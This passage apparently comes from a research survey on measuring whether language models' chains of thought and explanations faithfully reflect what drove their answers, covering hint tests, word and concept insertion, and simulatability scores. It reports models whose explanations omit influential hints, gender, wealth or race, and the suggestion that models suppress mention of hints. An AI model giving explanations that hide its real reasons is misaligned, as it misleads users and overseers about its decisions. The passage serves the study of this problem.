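These figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others presented it as part of the question's metadata, as what the automatic grader expected, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The last moved it to the top of the list of options. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 20% to 45% of trials, depending on the model.

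The five hints that added text were influential in 10,276 cases. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought in each case relied on the hint. The share it judged to have done so ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and the hint about their own earlier answer in 35.5%. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if models were hiding whatever would embarrass them. Perhaps a stolen answer key is so unusual that a model comments on it whether or not it affects the answer. These mention rates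 can't show whether this is so, because they leave out the cases where the hint had no influence.

Young also searched for keywords in both the models' reasoning and their final answers. On average, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% in their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. But the answers are much shorter than the reasoning, so brevity alone could explain the omission.

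### What counts as a mention

The reported rates depend heavily on how researchers decide whether an explanation mentions something. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed any case without a match to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged each case. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found that the model acknowledged the hint.

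| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. Both of DeepSeek-R1's scores are far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, but Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed since.

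The methods disagreed most about mentions of the professor. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the phrase search and panel accepted a mention that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. A model might write in its chain of thought that the professor favours answer C, then argue for C entirely from chemistry. A reader would learn that the question included the professor's opinion, but not that this opinion decided the answer. Claude Sonnet 4's stricter standard is closer to faithfulness, since an explanation can also name a factor to deny that it mattered. But Claude Sonnet 4 saw only the text, and Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct.

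All three methods assume that the model's words have their ordinary meaning. Suppose a model had learned to write "the professor is probably right" as a stock phrase for difficult questions. Each method could count the phrase as an honest disclosure whenever the professor's opinion changed the answer. To find out that the phrase was unrelated to the professor's influence, a researcher would also have to look at questions where the opinion didn't change the answer.

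### Is an omission a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since every explanation loses information. They tested three small models and confirmed that, by the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every combination of model, task and hint. They reasoned that if the omissions were due to compression, the hint should appear when the model explained itself several times.

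They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that followed the hint. If c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 with 16 responses, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking an answer, extra responses made little difference.

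A figure of 0.9 is possible even if the model rarely mentions the professor. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The model would omit the professor from 87% of its explanations, and a user normally sees only one. Zaman and Srivastava show that gemma-3-4b-it can report the hint, and they are right that an omission differs from a false statement. But if the professor's opinion decided the answer and the explanation cites only chemistry, the reader will be wrong about what would have changed the answer.

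Hint tests provide evidence only when models follow the hints. In Young's experiment, moving the wrong answer to the top of the list influenced the model's answer in only 186 of 5,976 trials. A model that followed a hint 1% of the time would provide about five usable cases from 498 questions, and those might be unusual cases in which it was almost undecided. Training models to ignore hints could also lower their mention rates without making their explanations worse. If a model stopped following the blatant hints it used to acknowledge, only the subtle ones it seldom mentions would remain in the calculation. The influence rates Young measured in early 2026 suggest that there were still plenty of cases to study, at least in those 12 models.

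### Inserted words

Hint tests check whether a model will admit to one kind of influence, usually one it shouldn't have followed. Inserting ordinary words tests a wider range of influences. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova and colleagues trained a helper model to find insertions that would change another model's prediction, and also tried inserting random words. If the prediction changed and the new explanation didn't mention the inserted word, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. In the worst combination of model and task, the helper produced such a case for 46.38% of the inputs. Adding the cases from random insertions brought the highest total to 59.04%. These are percentages of all the inputs tested, so they aren't directly comparable with the hint tests' results, which are percentages of the influenced cases.

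Random words that changed a prediction were missing from the explanation more often than the helper's words. The paper suggests that this was because the random words were rare in the data. This raises the objection that inserting random adjectives and adverbs produces strange sentences, so the test measures how models handle strange sentences. When Siegel and colleagues used random insertions in 2024, they had a language model rate how much sense each one made and kept the best 20%. They later found that many of these were still highly unnatural, and *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) kept only the best 5%.

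In one example from the later paper, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and was asked whether this implies that the man is outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8% to the answer that the text doesn't settle this. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", the model gave 93.8% to the answer that he is outdoors. It explained this answer by saying that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention the colour. An accurate explanation would be most useful in a case like this, where no reader would have guessed that the added word mattered. The oddness of an insertion therefore doesn't excuse leaving it out of the explanation, but the omission rate on such sentences may be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

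Researchers usually decide whether an explanation mentions an inserted word by searching for the word or another form of it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that this misses synonyms and ignores how the explanation uses the word. If the inserted word were "greyish", for example, the search would miss "The building's colour suggests an exterior view" but accept a nonsensical sentence containing "greyish".

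### Why mentioning everything tells the reader nothing

An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes Atanasova and colleagues' test. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Llama 2 70B. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, its explanations omitted influential words only 24.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the three tasks. But they also repeated large parts of the question, and mentioned words that had made no difference almost as often as influential ones.

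Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which uses every insertion, influential or not. They measure each word's influence by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion. The CCT score is the correlation between this influence and whether the explanation mentions the word. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when explanations mention influential words more often than others. Llama 2 70B scored 0.083 on ECQA. It scored 0.411 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, even though its explanations omitted a larger share of the influential words there (29.3%).

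The 2025 paper introduces a simpler version, phi-CCT, which records only whether the model's top answer changed. This makes it suitable for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. Suppose an experimenter makes 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 15 | 5 |
| The word didn't change the answer | 15 | 65 |

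The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, multiplies the two kinds of agreement and subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement. It then divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (15 × 65 − 5 × 15) / √(20 × 80 × 30 × 70) = 900 / 1,833 ≈ 0.49.

Someone who knows only that 20 of the 100 words changed the answer would give each word a 20% chance of being one of them. That chance rises to 15 in 30, or 50%, if the explanation mentions the word, and falls to 5 in 70, or about 7%, if it doesn't. The explanation therefore helps the reader tell which words influenced the model.

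Suppose a second model mentions 95% of the inserted words, whether or not they matter. It mentions 19 of the 20 influential words and 76 of the 80 others. Its mention rate for influential words is 95%, much higher than the first model's 75%, but the numerator of φ is 19 × 4 − 1 × 76 = 0. The chance that a mentioned word mattered is 19 in 95, or 20%, the same as for any inserted word. A model that mentions all 100 words never omits a real influence, but its explanations also don't help the reader tell which words mattered.

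Correlational tests can also compare explanations given before the answer with those given after it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for models that answer questions about images. On one dataset, the average correlation was 0.303 for explanations given afterwards and 0.200 for chains of thought. On the other, the figures were 0.264 and 0.129. The later explanations scored higher for every model on both datasets, although they can't have influenced the answers. For Llama 2 70B, later explanations scored higher on two tasks but lower on the third.

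### Rare influences and longer explanations

Correlation has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how often the insertions matter. Let t be the share of influential words that an explanation mentions, u the share of the others that it mentions, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of others. Siegel and colleagues show that

φ = √k (t − u) / √[(tk + u)((1 − t)k + 1 − u)].

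In the worked example, t is 75%, u is 18.75% and k is 20/80, which again gives a φ of 0.49. If half the insertions had changed the model's answer, with t and u the same, φ would have been 0.56. On one task, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer. At that rate, the same t and u would give a φ of about 0.17. A low φ can therefore be due as much to the words the experimenter chose to insert as to the model's explanations.

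When influential words are rare, mentioning a word that had no influence also lowers the correlation more than omitting one that did, so short explanations score higher. Siegel and colleagues avoid this by asking for explanations of five lengths and plotting t against u for each. They join the outermost points and measure the area underneath, which they call F-AUROC. A model whose mentions carry no information scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. With a single explanation length, the area is (1 + t − u)/2, so the model in the worked example would score 0.78 regardless of how many words were influential.

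Using these measures, Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger models gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones in the same family. Young found almost no relationship between size and mention rate in hint tests, but compared only 12 models, mostly from different families. The two studies also used different tasks. Siegel and colleagues note that on common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find convincing. A model could therefore score higher on faithfulness for these questions by becoming more humanlike in both its answers and its explanations. That wouldn't show that larger models are more open about reasons people would disapprove of.

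### Changing a concept instead of a word

Explanations usually refer to concepts such as a candidate's age or experience, not to single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore change one concept at a time. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 has to choose the better-qualified of two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When Matton and colleagues swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

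For larger tests, they use a second language model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question, rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed, and judge which concepts each explanation presents as influential. The causal effect of concept C on question x is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(answer | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | x) ),

where c′ stands for each alternative value of the concept. The effect that the explanations imply, EE(x, C), is the share of them that present C as influential, averaged over the original question and the changed versions. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

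One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent, or that it can't tell. GPT-4o gave these results:

| Concept | Effect on the answer (CE) | Share of explanations citing it (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| The men's tasks | 0.03 | 1.00 |
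| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation is −0.5, but a correlation across three concepts is unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that also draws on results from similar questions, which gives −0.34. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell because the situation was ambiguous. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, though the situation was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models avoid judgements about social groups. So the explanation left out a precaution, unlike most of the earlier examples, which left out a bias.

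GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question. Its answers depended heavily on the men's tasks, which its explanations always mentioned. Wealth also had an effect of 0.28 on its answers, but only 2% of its explanations mentioned it. Swapping the men's wealth more than doubled the probability that it would call the man asking for help incompetent. A good overall score can therefore hide the omission a user would most want to know about, so Matton and colleagues report the scores for each concept.

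They also tested the method on medical questions. One question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation (0.32), but none of the model's explanations presented it as influential. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

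Because of the cost, Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions for each task, and the models' overall scores have wide, overlapping margins of error. They also warn that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes when it rewrites questions, and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. For instance, if other details in the description imply a patient's mental state, removing the explicit statement would make little difference even if the model relied on that state.

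### Removing the words a model calls important

In all these tests, the experimenter chooses what to change, whereas Madsen and colleagues let the explanation determine the change. They ask a model to list the words it needs to tell whether a film review is positive, and replace those words with a marker for missing text. Then they ask the model to classify the censored review, with "unknown" as one of the options. If the model still gives its original answer, the explanation fails the test. In a variant, the model censors the review itself.

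Experimenters also ask models for counterfactual explanations. In one example, Llama 2 70B rejected a candidate for a senior software job. When asked to change no more than five words of the résumé so that it would say yes, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. The experimenters then gave it the edited résumé in a new conversation, and it said yes. The conversation has to be new, because otherwise the model might say yes only because it had just been told to aim for that answer.

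No kind of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, the edits were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, the word lists for Mistral and the self-censored reviews for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's edits were faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists were faithful on two of the other three tasks. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't generally trust such explanations. They add that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, since a different prompt might have produced a better explanation.

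But a model can also pass too easily by listing every word in a review, because removing them all leaves nothing to classify. Madsen and colleagues recognised this possibility but didn't see it happen. In the résumé example, the five-word limit prevents a model from passing by writing a new résumé.

Later models seem better at finding edits that work. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that with each doubling of model size, a model's own edit changed its answer about 12 percentage points more often. Larger models may know more about their own decisions, or they may just be better at guessing what would persuade any competent recruiter. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass without knowing anything about itself if it imitated people well enough both when deciding and when editing.

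### Agreement between outputs

This possibility supports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that many of these tests measure only self-consistency. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), the reasoning behind a model's prediction is usually unknown. The tests compare the model's answers with its explanations, both of which are outputs.

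This objection is stronger against passes than against failures. GPT-3.5's explanations of its hiring decisions never mentioned gender, but its preference reversed when the applicants' genders were swapped. No discovery about its computation could make those explanations complete. A pass is more ambiguous. A model that writes humanlike explanations may mention a word like "secretly" because people expect it to matter, without using any information about what decided its answer. An outsider who guessed which words mattered could also get a positive φ. Tests that score explanations by how well they help someone predict the model's behaviour can include such an outsider for comparison.

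The 2025 results suggest that using a model's probabilities, which Parcalabescu and Frank saw as an advantage of the original correlational test, matters less than they thought. Phi-CCT ignores the probabilities, yet it accounts for 92% of the variation in CCT scores across models, tasks and prompts. The probabilities give a finer measure of how far an answer moved, but they are still outputs of the model.

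Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. The explanation doesn't have to name anything, so researchers don't have to decide what counts as a mention. But the comparison doesn't account for what the explanation means. If the professor's opinion strongly influenced both the answer and the explanation "I disregarded the professor's opinion", the two patterns could match even though the explanation was false.

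## Tests that ask whether an explanation helps predict behaviour

Suppose a delivery robot says that it went to the blue room because it had seen a parcel there. If this explanation is accurate, a listener should be able to predict that the robot will go to the green room after seeing a parcel there instead. Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the system's behaviour on other inputs. Simulatability tests also avoid having to decide what counts as a mention.

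According to Sun, simulatability began as a measure of how accurately people could predict a model, and researchers later used other models in place of people. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two studies from 2020, one by Hase and Bansal that tested whether explanations helped users predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and one by Hase and colleagues that automated such tests for explanations in ordinary language. The second study also raised the problem that an explanation can give away the answer the observer is supposed to predict. Anyone who reads "the review calls the film a masterpiece, so it is positive" can repeat "positive" without learning how the model judges reviews. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests the observer on a different input, an approach called counterfactual simulatability. It scores explanations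 on generality (how far they let a reader infer the model's answers to unseen inputs) and precision (how often those inferences are right).

### Measuring what the explanation adds

An observer may predict a model's behaviour well without its explanation, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues compare predictions made with and without the explanation. They wanted a test that would keep working on newer models, which increasingly ignore planted hints.

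In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a reference model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and answer and predicts how the reference model will answer a slightly different question. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare both predictions with the reference model's actual answer to the new question.

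If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, they achieve 0.10 of a possible 0.30 improvement, so NSG is 0.33. The same rise from 0.50 to 0.60 would give only 0.20. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means predictors did better without them.

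The choice of the second question matters a lot. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method, which changes one concept at a time, to breast-cancer records, it produced an impossible patient, a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. If the second question is too far from the original, the explanation may not contain enough information to predict the answer. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, one also has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

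For six of their seven datasets, Mayne and colleagues therefore paired existing records that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. For the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, a program generated scenarios in which the models had to choose which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each dataset contributed 1,000 pairs. They tested 18 reference models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors.

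### How much the explanations helped

Overall, explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-5.2's explanations, predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. The smallest models scored worst, but above a modest size, scores had no consistent relationship with size. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

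The differences between tasks were larger. Average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes task and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made predictions of its moral choices less accurate.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) later tested smaller models on the same seven datasets, and its results suggest why diabetes predictions might be easy to explain. One model, Olmo3-7B, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. Its chain of thought named glucose as the deciding factor, and its NSG on this task was 76.7%. A model can state a simple rule like this in one sentence, but its moral choices may depend on several considerations at once, or on ones that its training discourages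 it from mentioning.

Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they too often predicted that the reference model would change its answer. In pairs where it kept the same answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* rightly presents this as a benefit of explanations, but a predictor could make the same correction if told only that the model seldom changes its answer.

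Cases where the answer changes are a better test of whether the explanation identified what mattered. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that in these cases, their models' chains of thought lowered predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. A perfect predictor of each model's usual answer would have gained 6 to 10 points. The models were small and their chains of thought were long, so the result may not apply to the shorter explanations that larger models give users. It is still worrying because people often want an explanation so that they know what would have changed the decision.

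### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, with the smallest models near the top of that range. These figures may overstate how often the explanation caused the errors, because the definition also counts cases where all five predictors would have been wrong without it.

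In one moral dilemma, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men and spared the women, but the explanation did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also reversed its choice after the swap.

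Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have produced either reversal. This matters because GPT-5.2 described its choice in another dilemma as arbitrary. If repeated trials showed that GPT-5.2 nearly always saved the women, its principle about swerving would be a poor explanation of its decision.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000, and explained this mainly by her occupation. It reversed its prediction for an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out at least one factor that affected the prediction. Because both features were changed at once, the comparison can't show which one mattered.

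The overall pattern doesn't suggest that models hide social bias, though these examples do. In the income task, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. In the breast-cancer task, they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features relevant to the task.

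### Limits set by the model's own randomness

Randomness in a model's answers limits how much any explanation can help predict them. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 60% of the time, the best prediction is "yes", which will be right 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated the resulting limit on NSG by sampling many answers from two models and calculating the score of an oracle that always predicted the most common one. The oracle's NSG would have been 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

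NSG gives an explanation no credit for indicating that the model's decision was close, because the test compares a single answer from the predictor with a single answer from the model. Mayne and colleagues suggest extending the test to compare the answers' probabilities, which would fix this.

They ran their experiments in January 2026, and developers have since released newer models. The October 2026 measurements by Lewis-Lim and colleagues cover three small open models rather than the strongest current ones. Before further training, these models' chains of thought had an NSG of 29.8% to 38.4%, with limits of 64.0% to 73.0%. These scores are close to the earlier ones, although the predictors and the kind of explanation were different.

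Lewis-Lim and colleagues then trained the models to reason more briefly. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. After one version of this training, Olmo3-7B's NSG on diabetes dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%. Its chains of thought still emphasised glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed it. But one method shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 65% and raised its NSG to 33.1%.

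NSG can also fall when a model becomes easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes models trained to behave more consistently with their stated rules. After training, predictors that hadn't seen the rules became more accurate, rising from 73.0% to 78.5% for one model, so the explanations had less room to improve predictions. A low NSG may therefore mean that the explanations are poor, that the model is erratic, or that its behaviour is easy to predict without them. Reporting accuracy with and without the explanations, along with the limit set by the model's randomness, makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

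### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider could?

An explanation might help a predictor only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease or employment. In that case, any competent model's explanation would help as much. If the reference model has privileged access, it has an advantage in explaining itself over an outsider with the same resources who sees only its inputs and outputs.

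To look for such an advantage, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the resulting NSG for the three strongest models in each family. The last column is the score for the outside explanations divided by the score for the model's own.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Share of the gain that remains |
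|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In one example, a model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted from an employee record that a new sales employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 emphasised her low salary and junior position for her age and education. In a second record, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read its own explanation of the first, but not when they read the other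 model's.

Mayne and colleagues take the results as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. In every model family, the model's own explanation did better than outside explanations, even those from stronger models. Private reasoning before answering can't fully explain this advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason this way and still had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 also kept an advantage with its reasoning switched off.

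A sceptic would reply that most of the gain is available without access to the model's computation, since explanations from another model family retained 88% to 95% of it. The outside model was also at a disadvantage, because it was explaining its own answer and had no reason to consider how the reference model might differ. If it had seen a hundred of the reference model's other answers and been asked to explain that model's decision, its explanations might have helped as much as the reference model's own. The swap test therefore doesn't give the outside model the equal resources that the definition of privileged access requires.

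Even a real advantage doesn't have to come from a model examining its own computation. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. The advantage could also arise because some prompts made the model write its explanation before its answer. An explanation that stressed salary could then have led it to an answer based on salary. If the model wrote and followed a similar explanation for the next employee, the first explanation would help predict the second answer without introspection.

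The success of outside explanations weakens the case for privileged access, but it doesn't show that the models' own explanations are inaccurate. If two models both base their decisions mainly on glucose, an explanation that names glucose is true of both.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a larger difference when they swapped chains of thought between models. They used pairs of reading comprehension questions about the same passage. With Llama-3-8B's chain of thought, a predictor's rate of getting that model's answers exactly right rose by 24.0 percentage points. When the predictor used the same text to predict other models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points. They conclude that most of the benefit came from reasoning about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

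This happens in one of their examples, where the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the chain of thought, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, the predictor correctly says that the model will decline to answer, but the same information about the passage would help it predict any careful reader's response.

This may also explain why the two studies differ on which explanations are most useful. In Hong and Roth's experiment, chains of thought produced gains of 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer produced gains of only 3 to 4. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen 3 models' explanations to users consistently scored higher than their chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. A patient's record is only a few lines long, so there are fewer facts for a chain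 of thought to highlight, and its length may make the deciding factors harder to find.

### Predictors are not people

Language models are cheap to use as predictors, but they may not react to explanations as people do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people as well as language models. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

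With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as modest and uneven, and warn that their sample was too small to measure small effects reliably. Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy, so these explanations may have made people more confident without giving them much more reason to be.

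The participants' written comments help explain why. An explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, and less useful when the question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. Sometimes a convincing detail led a participant to abandon a correct prediction. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

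Language models gained far more from a wider set of these explanations, with accuracy rising by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker predictor and about 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guesses on yes-or-no questions. This low agreement is a serious problem for using models to estimate how much explanations help people, but it matters less for finding out what information an explanation contains.

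The measured benefit of explanations depends on which model makes the predictions. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, reading explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%) and that of the more accurate GPT-5 mini from 77.9% to 83.2% (an NSG of 24%). The five predictors mostly agreed about which models gave the more useful explanations, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores.

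A predictor may also ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict text classifiers' answers, half of which were wrong. On several datasets, the predictors matched more than 70% of the classifiers' answers without seeing any examples or explanations. Adding explanations usually made little difference. In one set of biographies, an explanation that associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" had the same average score as one that used "scholarship" and "professor".

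Replacing the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 0" prevented predictors from answering directly, but it let an explanation score best just by revealing which profession each label stood for, without describing how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues tested only predictors of up to 15 billion parameters, without reasoning, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. NSG subtracts predictors' accuracy without the explanation, so it doesn't give credit for what they could already guess. But it will still underestimate an informative explanation if the predictor doesn't use it.

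### What a correct prediction leaves open

An explanation can give a correct rule for a model's behaviour without describing the computation behind it. For example, NSG can't distinguish the two-lamp robots, because the same sentence perfectly predicts what both do.

NSG can also miss that an explanation names the wrong deciding factor when that factor usually accompanies the right one, as the parcel accompanied the open door. To find out whether a model relies on position or salary, an experimenter needs records like that of an executive on a very low salary. Mayne and colleagues object to this artificial record because no such person appears in the real data. Realistic pairs show how explanations perform in ordinary use, but they can be worse than unrealistic ones for separating causes.

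An explanation's score on a prediction test depends on both its accuracy and whether the predictor can understand it. The robot that uses English words as a private code would score badly with any predictor who didn't know the code. The low score would be fair, but it wouldn't show whether the problem was the robot's account of the cause or its use of words.

The form of an explanation can affect how much it helps, even when its terms are familiar. In their reading-comprehension study, Hong and Roth used a separate program to find the parts of a passage that most influenced a model's answer. Naming the most influential sentence improved predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the most influential word made almost no difference, because a single word gave the predictor too little context. Having a language model rewrite the findings more fluently added only about 2 points.

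Finally, an average such as an NSG of 35% doesn't show whether a particular explanation is right, which is what a company needs to know when it asks why its coding agent deleted a database. The model's stated confidence may help somewhat. Across the 18 models, explanations improved predictions by 11.9 percentage points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 when it reported low confidence, although this pattern was not consistent among the smaller open models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also warns that NSG may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Its tests gave models no clear incentive to misreport, so a model could do well on them and still give a false account when it had such an incentive.

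## Tests that alter the explanation or look inside the model

Prediction tests examine only what goes into the model and what comes out. Researchers can learn more about what caused an answer by altering the model's written reasoning while the model is using it. They can also examine the inside of the network and compare what they find with what the model wrote.

### Editing the chain of thought

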